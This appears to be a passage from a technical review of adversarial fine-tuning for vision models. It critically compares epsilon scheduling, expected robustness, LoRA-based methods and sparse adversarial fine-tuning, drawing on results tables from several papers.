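With ε fixed at 4/255, Swin-B reached 7.7% clean and 4.8% robust accuracy on the aircraft dataset, where random guessing gives 1%. None of the six networks exceeded 8.4% clean accuracy there. Yet Swin-B trained the same way reached 80.0% clean and 57.2% robust accuracy on Caltech256.

Ngnawé and colleagues call this suboptimal transfer, meaning clean accuracy well below what the same network reaches after ordinary fine-tuning. To see how it grows with the budget, they trained Swin-B and ViT-B on all five datasets with budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Even 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10% everywhere. The term is rather broad, because gaining robustness normally lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and a model that became robust with only this normal loss would still count as a case of suboptimal transfer. In the aircraft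 result, however, the network lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness.

It's hard to predict which dataset a model will do poorly on. At 4/255, Swin-B had 72.3% clean accuracy on the birds and 61.9% on the dogs, while ViT-B had 42.8% on the birds and 56.4% on the dogs.

### Learning starts late

In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy climbs from the first epoch. At a fixed ε of 4/255, it stays near chance at first, then rises sharply around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues define the delay as the time until clean validation accuracy passes 5%. The delay grows with ε and has a correlation above 90% with the severity of suboptimal transfer.

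Part of that correlation comes from how the delay is defined. Runs that never pass 5% in 50 epochs have the longest possible delay and a final accuracy of at most 5%. But a long delay may also lower the final accuracy directly, because the learning rate follows a cosine curve towards zero. At epoch 30 of 50 it is down to about 35% of its peak (ignoring the initial warm-up), so a network that begins to learn then has only 20 epochs left and takes ever smaller steps. All the runs here stopped at 50 epochs, and much longer fixed-ε training would help to show whether the delay itself lowers the accuracy or whether hard tasks cause both.

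Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues also report in *LORE* that adversarial fine-tuning of visual encoders is often unstable early on and ends with worse performance on clean data.

### The schedule

Epsilon scheduling multiplies the target budget ε_g by a factor α that depends on the epoch t:

$$\epsilon(t)=\alpha(t)\,\epsilon_g,\qquad \alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

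The network trains only on clean images before epoch T₁. The perturbation budget ε then increases linearly until T₂, and from T₂ onwards training is ordinary adversarial training at the target ε. Setting T₁ and T₂ to zero gives the fixed-ε method.

Ngnawé and colleagues used T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 for every network and dataset. They took both numbers from Swin-B on the aircraft, the worst case in their first experiment. In that case, ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11, and the average delay at fixed ε was about 37 epochs. With a target of 4/255, the budget is zero until epoch 12, then rises by 0.16/255 per epoch until it reaches 4/255 at epoch 37 and stays there. At epoch 20, for example, it is (20 − 12)/25 × 4/255 = 1.28/255. For a target of 8/255, all these budgets double.

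The schedule also saves computation if the code skips the attack while ε is zero. With seven attack steps, this would cut the work across the 50 epochs by a little over a fifth.

### Two losses that compete

Ngnawé and colleagues base their explanation on the loss on clean validation images (clean loss) and the loss on attacked ones (adversarial loss), both tracked during training. They plot the two losses for Swin-B on the cars dataset.

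Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the clean loss quickly and raises the adversarial loss. Training at a fixed ε of 4/255 barely reduces the adversarial loss in the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss stays nearly equal to it. A network that gives each of the 196 car models the same probability has a loss of ln 196 ≈ 5.3 on any image, attacked or not. If the network begins to use its pretrained features, its clean loss drops, but the attack can exploit those features to push the adversarial loss above 5.3. Fixed-ε training minimizes only the adversarial loss, so ignoring the image can be the better option for a long time. Ngnawé and colleagues give a more general explanation, that the robust objective distorts the features the task needs, but the nearly equal losses fit the more specific explanation that the network is ignoring the image well.

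The schedule avoids the trap by starting with ε at zero, where the loss does not penalize the network for using the features. By the time the attack is strong enough to matter, the network already has a low clean loss. The adversarial loss then falls as ε rises, while the clean loss increases only slightly. Around epoch 37, the scheduled run has about the same adversarial loss as the fixed-ε run and a much lower clean loss.

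Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that the two methods settle in different local minima, low points of the loss where small weight changes no longer help. The curves show that the two runs end up in different places, but they come from one network on one dataset. They also can't show whether the fixed run had settled or would have kept improving with more epochs.

### Results at 4/255 and 8/255

The table gives clean / robust accuracy in %, averaged over the six networks:

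| Dataset | Fixed 4/255 | Scheduled 4/255 | Fixed 8/255 | Scheduled 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4 / 3.5 | 69.2 / 29.8 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 64.8 / 20.5 |
| Cars | 25.7 / 14.2 | 82.4 / 45.3 | 4.7 / 2.5 | 77.3 / 28.5 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 47.2 / 23.6 | 77.4 / 34.6 | 19.5 / 5.3 | 70.2 / 17.4 |
| Dogs | 46.0 / 18.8 | 70.8 / 21.5 | 20.0 / 5.7 | 59.0 / 8.6 |
| Caltech256 | 65.4 / 43.0 | 81.0 / 48.9 | 50.4 / 25.7 | 75.5 / 33.6 |

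On the aircraft dataset at an attack strength of 4/255, scheduling raised Swin-B's clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and its robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. For the CLIP ConvNeXt-B, clean accuracy rose from 3.1% to 81.7% and robust accuracy from 2.5% to 50.7%. Scheduling improved clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, at both attack strengths.

The results for robust accuracy are more mixed. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 settings, by 0.1 to 5.3 points. In all nine, the fixed run had learned the task, with a clean accuracy of at least 56%. Only 13 of the 30 fixed runs reached that level. Among those 13, the schedule clearly improved robust accuracy in three (Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B on the cars, and the CLIP ConvNeXt-B on Caltech256) and tied in one. So most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from settings where the fixed run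 had failed. When the fixed run already works, the schedule mainly improves clean accuracy and sometimes slightly reduces robustness. Results on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, fit this pattern. At 4/255, the fixed Swin-B already had 97.2% clean and 85.1% robust accuracy there, and the schedule raised these to 98.6% and 85.5%.

At 8/255, runs with a fixed attack strength fail much more often, and the schedule gives higher robust accuracy in 27 of the 30 settings. (The paper's text gives the count as 28, but its results include three exceptions, one of them a difference of 0.03 points.) Some of these improvements are hardly useful. With the schedule, ViT-B on the aircraft dataset has 57.0% clean accuracy and 6.7% robust accuracy, so it still misclassifies nearly every attacked image.

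The schedule changes the results most for the CLIP models, which were the two worst starting points at a fixed 4/255, with average clean accuracies of 12.7% for ViT-B and 24.1% for ConvNeXt-B. With the schedule, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B has the highest average robust accuracy of the six networks, at 49.1%, and the CLIP ViT-B reaches 39.1%, compared with 22.7% for the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet. This is directly relevant to the poor CLIP results of Hua and colleagues. On Caltech256 at 8/255, the CLIP ViT-B of Ngnawé and colleagues had 23.0% clean and 7.3% robust accuracy with a fixed budget, but 70.7% and 33.7% with the schedule. Their robust ViT-B still did better, with 73.2% and 41.9% at a fixed budget, but most of CLIP's apparent weakness was due to the training recipe.

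### Expected robustness

A model that gains nine points of clean accuracy and loses five points of robust accuracy is hard to rank. Ngnawé and colleagues propose a single number for this, expected robustness, which is the accuracy a model would have on average if the attacker's budget were drawn at random, with equal chances, between zero and the target ε_g. They estimate it by measuring accuracy at each whole step of 1/255 and averaging neighbouring values. For a target of 4/255,

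$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac14\sum_{i=0}^{3}\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{i/255}+\mathrm{Acc}_{(i+1)/255}}{2}$$

Suppose network A has accuracies of 80, 70, 58, 44 and 30% at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 255. The averages of neighbouring values are 75, 64, 51 and 37%, and their mean, 56.75%, is A's expected robustness. Network B has accuracies of 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40% at the same budgets, so its expected robustness is 50%. A scores higher, although B is ten points more accurate against the full attack, at 4/255.

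Clean accuracy has a direct weight of only one eighth in this sum, but its influence is larger because accuracy under tiny perturbations tends to follow it. When accuracy falls in a straight line as ε grows, as it does for network B, expected robustness is exactly the midpoint between clean and robust accuracy. Real curves at 4/255 are close to straight. Scheduled Swin-B on the aircraft, for example, has a midpoint of 52.9% and an expected robustness of 53.75%. At this budget, a point of clean accuracy therefore counts about as much as a point of robust accuracy. At 8/255 the curves bend more, so expected robustness adds more information beyond the midpoint. Scheduled CLIP ConvNeXt-B on the cars has a midpoint of 72.6% and an expected robustness of 77.1%.

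The schedule gives higher expected robustness than the fixed budget in all 30 settings at both budgets, including the nine where its robust accuracy is lower. ResNet-50 on Caltech256 is typical of those nine. Clean accuracy rises from 67.5% to 76.6%, robust accuracy falls from 40.0% to 34.7%, and expected robustness rises from 53.7% to 55.7%.

Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the attacker. Ngnawé and colleagues defend the metric as more realistic than assuming that every input has been attacked at full strength. If attacks are rare, the metric gives clean accuracy too little weight. For this ResNet-50, a user who expects only clean images and full-strength attacks would prefer the scheduled model as long as fewer than about 63% of the images are attacks. But an attacker with a budget of 4/255 has little reason to pick a smaller one at random, and in a security application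 the attacked inputs may be the only ones that matter. Robust accuracy at the target budget is the right measure for such uses, and by that measure scheduling made the results worse in the nine settings. Ngnawé and colleagues accept that the uniform distribution is a default, which users can replace. The choice of distribution doesn't matter for the rescued runs, where clean and robust accuracy both rise.

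### How much of the gap to robust weights remains

The same experiment with robust starting weights shows what the schedule can't replace. These are the results for Swin-B at 4/255 (clean / robust accuracy, in %):

| Dataset | Standard, fixed | Standard, scheduled | Robust, fixed | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 56.5 | 77.2 / 49.9 |
| Cars | 60.2 / 29.7 | 84.7 / 43.2 | 83.1 / 60.1 | 86.6 / 54.2 |
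| Caltech256 | 80.0 / 57.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 | 82.6 / 61.1 | 84.9 / 58.7 |

On the aircraft dataset, the standard network fine-tuned with epsilon scheduling has almost the same clean accuracy as the robust network fine-tuned with a fixed budget, but its robust accuracy is 24.5 points lower. The gap in robust accuracy is 16.9 points on the cars dataset and 4.7 points on Caltech256. Robust pretraining therefore still matters most on the datasets where the fixed budget failed worst.

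The cars are an exception. At 4/255, the scheduled ConvNeXt-B with standard CLIP weights reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy. The best network with robust weights, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet, reached 86.1% and 68.4% with a fixed budget. The CLIP network also led at 8/255, with 55.2% robust accuracy against 50.0%. The two networks also differ in their pretraining data, and CLIP's billions of captioned web images probably include many cars whose captions name the model. On the aircraft and Caltech256, the robust ConvNeXt-B stayed ahead by 11 and 14 points of robust accuracy at 4/255.

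Scheduling does little for networks that are already robust. Ngnawé and colleagues tried it on four such networks with the aircraft, cars and Caltech256 datasets. It raised clean accuracy every time but lowered robust accuracy in 11 of 12 settings at each budget. They write that expected robustness still improves overall, but at 4/255 it rose in only 6 of the 12 settings, and on the aircraft dataset it fell for all four networks. The 12 epochs of clean training followed by a weak attack seem to remove some of the robustness these networks start with.

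### Which part of the schedule matters

To separate the effects of the clean phase and the ramp, Ngnawé and colleagues varied T₁ and T₂ for Swin-B on the cars (clean / robust accuracy, in %):

| T₁ | T₂ | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed) | 60.2 / 31.9 | 6.5 / 3.2 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.7 / 40.2 | 36.2 / 10.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 / 40.3 | 75.4 / 19.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 78.4 / 48.2 | 68.0 / 24.2 |
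| 5 | 25 | 81.1 / 48.6 | 74.8 / 26.0 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 / 47.3 | 78.1 / 26.6 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7 / 43.2 | 78.0 / 23.5 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 / 35.8 | 81.1 / 16.6 |

Training on clean data and then jumping to full attack strength is the worst option. With both values at 12, the network had learned the task well by epoch 12, but it collapsed when the attack began and didn't recover in the remaining 38 epochs. This network's final layer was trained before the attack, so a random final layer can't be the only cause of the failures at fixed ε.

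A ramp without a clean phase works if it is slow enough. Stretching it over all 50 epochs gives 82.3% clean accuracy, close to the full schedule's result. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that T₂, which sets the steepness, has the most influence, but the clean phase can matter just as much. At 8/255, training on clean data for five epochs and then ramping until epoch 12 gives 68.0% clean accuracy, while ramping from epoch 0 to epoch 12 gives 36.2%, even though the first ramp is steeper.

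Training longer at full attack strength improves robustness. With T₁ at 12, lowering T₂ from 50 to 30 raises robust accuracy at 4/255 from 35.8% to 47.3%, while clean accuracy falls by less than two points. The default T₂ of 37 is not the best in this grid, since at 8/255 a T₂ of 30 gives slightly higher clean and robust accuracy. This is mild evidence that the researchers didn't pick the defaults to flatter the method. Anyone who cares mainly about robustness has a reason to end the ramp earlier.

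To test whether the order of the budgets matters or only their average, they also drew each epoch's ε at random between zero and the target. The average budget is then half the target, almost the same as the default schedule's average over its 50 epochs. At 4/255, Swin-B reached 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy on the aircraft dataset with random budgets, against 73.8% and 32.0% with the schedule. The CLIP ConvNeXt-B failed, with 7.1% clean accuracy. Strong attacks in the first few epochs do lasting harm even when weaker ones follow.

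According to Ngnawé and colleagues, earlier work on adversarial training from scratch found that increasing epsilon linearly helped vision transformers but did little for ResNets. In fine-tuning, the schedule raised ResNet-50's average clean accuracy at 4/255 from 37.3% to 67.8%. Its average robust accuracy rose only from 17.0% to 20.1%, and nearly all of that gain came from the two datasets where the fixed-epsilon runs had failed.

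### AutoAttack, tuning and the missing explanation

AutoAttack took at least four hours per model, compared with five minutes or less for APGD, so Ngnawé and colleagues used it only for Swin-B on the aircraft and car datasets. The models trained with the schedule had only slightly lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than under APGD. On aircraft, it fell from 32.0% to 31.4% at 4/255 and from 22.4% to 21.5% at 8/255, and on cars it fell by 1.2 and 0.6 points. This is reassuring for these four models, and there is no obvious reason the others would behave differently, since the schedule ends in ordinary adversarial training.

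The fixed-ε baseline may be poorly tuned. The researchers chose the learning rate and weight decay with a 30-minute automatic search, run only for the fixed budget, and reused the values for the schedule. This should favor the baseline, but the search was short relative to a full run, which takes between 15 minutes and an hour, and this type of search drops weak candidates early. On the aircraft dataset, clean accuracy at fixed ε stays near chance for 30 epochs, so the search may have had no useful signal for comparing settings. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which used a 140-minute search, fixed-ε training from standard weights produced the top-ranked network. Poor tuning may therefore explain some of the failures here, and better settings for the fixed budget might close part of the gap.

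Runs near failure also seem unstable. For Swin-B on the cars at a fixed 8/255, clean accuracy is 13.2% in the main results but 6.5% in the AutoAttack comparison and the T₁–T₂ grid. The significance tests compare the two methods across the 30 settings, not across repeated runs, so they can't measure this variation. The scheduled results differ from the failed ones by far more than this roughly seven-point gap, but the small differences in the nine disputed settings could be noise.

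Ngnawé and colleagues call the schedule a heuristic. They do not explain why learning starts so much later on some tasks than on others, or why robust accuracy can stay low after clean accuracy has recovered. A theory might also predict how steep a ramp a given network can tolerate. Finding this currently takes a grid of trial runs. All their experiments update every weight, and they leave open whether the schedule would also help LoRA and similar methods.

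## Updating few weights: LoRA adapters and sparse fine-tuning

Epsilon scheduling still updates every weight of the network. LoRA and sparse fine-tuning (which trains a small selection of the original weights) can be used to try to make a standard pretrained model robust by training only about 5% as many weights. Both need far less memory for gradients and optimizer state, but neither reduces the computation needed for the attack.

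### What LoRA saves

A linear layer computes h = Wx, where W is a d by k matrix. LoRA freezes W and trains two matrices of rank r:

$$h = Wx + BAx,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

Each of the twelve layers of ViT-B has three 768 by 768 matrices that produce the attention queries, keys and values, and two feed-forward matrices that expand 768 features to 3,072 and reduce them back to 768. At rank 32, LoRA adds 32 × (768 + 768) = 49,152 trainable numbers for each attention matrix and 32 × (768 + 3,072) = 122,880 for each feed-forward matrix. The total is 393,216 per layer, compared with about 6.5 million in the five frozen matrices. Across twelve layers it is 4.72 million, equal to 5.5% of the network's 85.2 million weights.

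The optimizer stores a gradient and at least one running average for every weight it trains. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, at four bytes per number, this takes about 680 MB of memory for full fine-tuning of ViT-B and 38 MB for LoRA. The saving is larger for larger models. But training also stores the activations of every layer for the backward pass, and LoRA doesn't reduce those.

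LoRA hardly changes the amount of computation. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit, passing gradients back through the layers takes another, and computing gradients for all the weights takes a third. Each attack step needs the first two and the weight update needs all three, so with ten attack steps, full fine-tuning takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units per batch. LoRA skips most of the weight-gradient unit, so it takes about 22, plus the computation for its own small matrices.

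Measured times differ from this estimate in both directions. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports that a LoRA step took 1.63 seconds, compared with 1.12 for full fine-tuning, and that LoRA reduced peak memory only from 6.55 to 6.13 GiB. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that LoRA was faster, taking 8.1 hours compared with 11.2 for full fine-tuning. The attack code may explain the difference. If the program computes gradients for all trainable weights in every attack step and then discards them, full fine-tuning takes 33 units instead of 23, and LoRA saves a third of the time. Neither paper gives enough detail to confirm this.

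### FullLoRA: giving the adapter its own LayerNorm

Each block of a vision transformer begins with a LayerNorm, which standardizes the features of each image patch, multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Yuan and colleagues trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 once on clean images and once adversarially, and compared the average absolute value of each type of parameter in each layer. The LayerNorm scales and biases differed most between the two models. Plain LoRA freezes them, so its adapters have to learn a correction from features that are still scaled for a non-robust network. The comparison is rather crude because two weight matrices can have the same average absolute value and still be completely different.

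Their module, LNLoRA, puts a new trainable LayerNorm in front of the adapter:

$$h = Wx + BA\left(\alpha\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta\right)$$

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of one patch's features, and α and β are the new scale and bias. The frozen matrix W still receives the old features. The new scale adds less than it seems to, since A could learn the same scaling, and β only adds a constant to the output. Plain LoRA can't reproduce the division by σ(x), which differs from patch to patch. The benefit must come from this division, from the constant, or from easier optimization.

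The full method, FullLoRA, also places these modules in the layer that embeds the image patches and in the classification head. On CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD at 8/255 in training and 40 epochs, the ablation gave these results:

| What is trained in ViT-B | Trainable weights | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.15M | 82.83% | 48.26% | 11.17 |
| LoRA in attention and feed-forward blocks | 4.72M | 84.11% | 45.13% | 8.10 |
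| LoRA there and in the head | 4.74M | 84.36% | 45.59% | 8.17 |
| LoRA there and in the patch embedding | 4.74M | 84.21% | 45.67% | 8.18 |
| LoRA in all four places | 4.77M | 85.55% | 46.26% | 8.23 |
| FullLoRA (all four, with LayerNorm) | 4.85M | 87.12% | 46.94% | 8.38 |

FullLoRA gains 1.81 points of robust accuracy over plain LoRA. Adapting more layers accounts for 1.13 points and the LayerNorm for 0.68. Compared with full fine-tuning, FullLoRA loses 1.3 points of robust accuracy and gains 4.3 points of clean accuracy, but trains only 5.7% as many weights. At rank 8, with 1.27 million trainable weights, it reaches 45.1% under AutoAttack, the same as plain LoRA at rank 32.

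The order is the same on the other datasets. Plain LoRA, FullLoRA and full fine-tuning reach 22.5%, 25.8% and 27.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, and 18.4%, 20.8% and 22.1% on TinyImageNet, which has smaller images from 200 ImageNet classes. On ImageNet they reach 42.3%, 45.2% and 47.4%. The ImageNet figures are surprisingly high for a budget of 8/255, given that Jeddi and colleagues reached 43.0% at 2/255 with a different network and a weaker attack.

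Yuan and colleagues also found that FullLoRA's weights end up closer than LoRA's to those of the fully fine-tuned network. To measure the distance, they merged the adapter's LayerNorm into the block's own LayerNorm, although they acknowledge that LNLoRA can't be merged into the frozen weights for inference. The network they measured is therefore not quite the one whose accuracy they tested. They also didn't test plain LoRA with the original LayerNorms unfrozen, which would be a natural comparison. Training the LayerNorms alone gave only 35.6% clean and 21.0% robust accuracy.

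*Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024) independently compared plain LoRA with FullLoRA on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B. Plain LoRA reached 47.25% accuracy under AutoAttack and FullLoRA 47.14%, so the advantage of adding the LayerNorm seems to depend on the training recipe.

Cutting training time substantially requires an attack that takes less compute. When Yuan and colleagues combined FullLoRA with AGAT, which discards the image patches that receive the least attention, training time fell from 8.4 hours to 3.9 and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.9% to 41.0%.

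### A different start for LoRA, and a mixture of losses

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes LoRA's starting values. Its method, AdvLoRA, groups the columns of each pretrained matrix into as many clusters as the adapter's rank, which is ten here. The cluster centres and the columns' distances from them become the first values of the adapter's two small matrices, and a short optimization then brings the product of the two close to the pretrained matrix. A trainable factor, initially 0.001, scales the adapter so that training starts near the original network. Ji and colleagues tested this on BLIP, a vision-language model, by retrieving captions from attacked images and attacked images from captions. On the MSCOCO dataset, average recall was 76.1% for AdvLoRA, 73.7% for full fine-tuning and 57.7% for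 plain LoRA. AdvLoRA trained 2.8 million weights, compared with 223 million for full fine-tuning, but training took 94% as long. The plain LoRA baseline looks faulty, since LoRA trained without any attacks scored 58.4% on the same test. On the smaller Flickr30K dataset, AdvLoRA led plain LoRA by only 1.9 points. The attack budget was also small, at 1/255 with three attack steps, so these results are weak evidence about robustness at 8/255.

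Hyper Adversarial Tuning trains LoRA adapters for four losses in one run: classic adversarial training, TRADES, MART (which gives misclassified examples more weight) and DKL (a modified form of the KL term). A small hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, generates all the adapters. Each batch uses one randomly chosen loss, so training with four losses takes no more epochs than training with one. Lv and colleagues average the four sets of adapters at the end. On CIFAR-10 this reached 85.5% clean accuracy and 50.3% under AutoAttack. Full fine-tuning reached 87.2% and 48.6% with the classic loss, and 85.1% and 49.2% with DKL. The hypernetwork has 18.3 million trainable weights, about a fifth as many as ViT-B and nearly four times as many as FullLoRA. Much of the gain seems to come from mixing losses. With two losses the method scored 48.2% under AutoAttack, slightly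 below full fine-tuning with the classic loss, and each added loss raised the score. Lv and colleagues didn't try the same mixture with full fine-tuning, which might gain as much. On the larger ViT-L, full fine-tuning with DKL was still slightly more robust (51.1% against 50.9%).

### Sparse adversarial fine-tuning

LoRA changes every entry of the matrices it adapts, but only in a few directions. Sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT), the method of Wang and colleagues, changes few entries and lets each of them move freely. It starts with one epoch of adversarial training on the whole network, during which it records how large the gradient of the loss on attacked images is for every weight:

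$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,|\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)|\,\big]$$

This score is the weight's saliency. SAFT ranks the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices by saliency, gives the top 5% a mask value m_i of 1 and the rest 0, and keeps this mask for all later training. Each update multiplies the gradient by the mask:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta^t)\big)$$

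where η is the learning rate and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose four weights have saliencies of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 and the mask keeps one in four. If the next gradient is (0.2, −0.7, 0.1, 0.4) and η is 0.1, the first weight falls by 0.02 and the others don't move, even though two of them now have larger gradients. Because the score averages absolute values, it also ranks a weight highly if its gradient keeps changing sign and would have moved the weight back and forth.

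The method builds on the finding that adversarial gradients are concentrated in a small share of the weights. In ViT-B on CIFAR-10, 5% of the weights carry 67.7% of the accumulated gradient. The share is 61.9% on CIFAR-100, 63.6% on TinyImageNet and 43.2% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues don't give the same figure for training on clean images, so the concentration may be a general property of these networks, largely unrelated to attacks.

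The results for ViT-B at 8/255 are below. The CIFAR-10 column also includes PGD-20, which is PGD with twenty steps.

| Method | Trainable weights | CIFAR-10: clean / PGD-20 / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean / AutoAttack | TinyImageNet: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2M | 85.04 / 43.60 / 41.16 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 58.82 / 14.92 |
| LoRA | 4.7M | 79.51 / 41.58 / 38.63 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 55.53 / 4.89 |
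| LNLoRA | 4.8M | 79.59 / 41.79 / 39.07 | 61.05 / 19.80 | 56.03 / 5.73 |
| SAFT | 3.1M | 82.55 / 44.41 / 41.61 | 62.60 / 21.80 | 54.40 / 14.34 |

SAFT beats LoRA on CIFAR-10 by 3.04 points of clean accuracy, 2.83 under PGD-20 and 2.98 under AutoAttack. It also beats LoRA on two other transformers and with the TRADES and MART losses. With a 1% mask, SAFT still reaches 40.8% under AutoAttack. The 5% mask has 3.1 million weights, although 5% of ViT-B's weights would be 4.3 million, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The results against full fine-tuning are mixed. SAFT is 0.45 points ahead under AutoAttack for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, but about two to three points behind for ViT-S and Swin-B, and 4.2 points behind with MART.

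Wang and colleagues suggest that SAFT can beat full fine-tuning because updating fewer weights reduces overfitting to the training attacks. Their results on CIFAR-10.1, a test set of newly collected images from CIFAR-10's ten classes, support this. PGD-20 accuracy there was 28.2% for SAFT, 27.1% for LoRA and 25.1% for full fine-tuning.

The baselines in this comparison are weak, however. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, with the same type of network, dataset, test budget and number of epochs, full fine-tuning scored 48.3% under AutoAttack and plain LoRA 45.1%, both higher than SAFT's 41.6%. The learning rate may explain part of the gap. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA, whose small matrices often need larger steps, while Wang and colleagues state a single rate of 0.04 for every method. The learning rate can't explain all of it, because Lv and colleagues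 report a rate of 0.1 for all their runs and still got 47.3% from LoRA. Whatever the cause, SAFT's 2.98-point lead over LoRA comes from a recipe in which LoRA performed far below its best known result.

SAFT reduced peak memory use to 5.58 GiB, about 15% less than full fine-tuning. A training step took 1.11 seconds, the same as with full fine-tuning, because the backward pass still computes gradients for all the weights before the mask discards most of them.

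### Testing the claim that robustness sits in few weights

Wang and colleagues call the selected weights "robustness-critical parameters" and argue that robustness is encoded in them. To test this, they set 5% of a trained network's weights to zero and measured accuracy again without further training (clean / PGD-20, in %):

| Weights set to zero | Fully fine-tuned network | SAFT network |
|---|---|---|
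| None | 85.04 / 43.60 | 82.55 / 44.41 |
| Random 5% | 81.83 / 39.48 | 76.41 / 39.86 |
| Largest 5% | not reported | 62.69 / 18.75 |
| Highest adversarial saliency, 5% | 29.82 / 3.70 | 30.60 / 6.23 |

Zeroing the high-saliency weights nearly eliminates robust accuracy, but it also lowers clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. The network can't be robust on the 70% of ordinary images it now gets wrong, so much of the fall in robust accuracy follows from the fall in clean accuracy.

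The share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified under attack gives a fairer comparison. In the fully fine-tuned network, it falls from 51% to 12% when the high-saliency weights are set to zero. Zeroing a random 10% of the weights lowers clean accuracy to 66.5% but leaves the share at 48%. This supports some special link between the selected weights and robustness. But in the SAFT network, zeroing the largest weights, which Wang and colleagues chose without using any attack, also reduces the share, from 54% to 30%. Removing important weights seems to bring images closer to the decision boundary in general, which makes every attack easier. A better control, which the zeroing tests don't include, would zero the weights with the highest saliency on clean images.

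Another problem with zeroing the selected weights is that it removes what they learned in pretraining along with what adversarial training added. Resetting them to their pretrained values would isolate the change. For the SAFT network, this reset gives back the pretrained network, which has 0% robust accuracy. Changing 3.1 million weights is therefore enough to raise ViT-B's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 41.6%. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the zeroing test.

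The claim that robustness sits in these particular weights needs more evidence than that, since another set might work too. Wang and colleagues tried three alternatives, training 5% of the weights each time. Random weights gave 52.3% clean and 11.9% PGD-20 accuracy, the largest weights gave 38.3% and 22.2%, and the weights with the highest saliency on clean images gave 54.3% and 25.4%. SAFT reached 82.6% and 44.4%. The clean-saliency set shares 31% of its weights with SAFT's. These gaps are large, but the choice of weights also affects training speed. With one learning rate for all runs, weights with large adversarial gradients move fastest, so the other sets may have learned too slowly. Tuning the learning rate for each set would separate the two explanations.

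The selection also changes during training. After ten epochs of SAFT, the recomputed top 5% of weights overlaps with the original mask by only 55.7%, and the overlap stays near that level until the end. This is still about eleven times the 5% expected by chance. Masks computed with four different attacks on the same network overlapped by 83% to 92%, so the selection depends little on the attack, at least among attacks of the same type and size. These experiments show that a small, well-chosen set of weights can be enough to make the network robust, but not that robustness is located only in those weights.

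### Why few-weight training works here and failed elsewhere

Hua and colleagues found that parameter-efficient methods performed much worse when starting from standard weights than from robust ones, and some of their runs failed to train. But their LoRA result on CIFAR-10 agrees with later work by Yuan and colleagues. Starting from a standard ViT-B, Hua and colleagues got 82.4% clean accuracy and 47.7% robust accuracy under ten PGD steps, while Yuan and colleagues got 84.1% and 50.0% under twenty. The two groups' results conflict mostly on other datasets and tuning methods.

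The failed LoRA run was on Caltech256, which has less than a third as many training images as CIFAR-10. Forty epochs on CIFAR-10 include two million attacked images. Matching that number on Caltech256 would take about 137 epochs, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that under a fixed full-strength attack some networks don't start learning for 30 epochs or more. LoRA can still work on a small dataset, since Yuan and colleagues' plain LoRA reached 60.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on Imagenette with 13,000 training images. But Imagenette has only ten easy classes, all from ImageNet, on which the network was pretrained. None of the LoRA and sparse methods above has been tested on the harder case of a small dataset with hundreds of similar classes.

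LoRA's results on TinyImageNet depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Plain LoRA reached 18.4% under AutoAttack in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues but 4.9% in those of Wang and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, Wang and colleagues used 64 by 64, and their learning rates for LoRA differed by a factor of 125. Full fine-tuning reached 22.1% at the high resolution and 14.9% at the low one, so resolution probably explains part of the difference for every method, and the learning rate may explain why LoRA lost so much more. Wang and colleagues attribute LoRA's low result to the distance between the task and the pretraining data, but TinyImageNet's photographs come from ImageNet.

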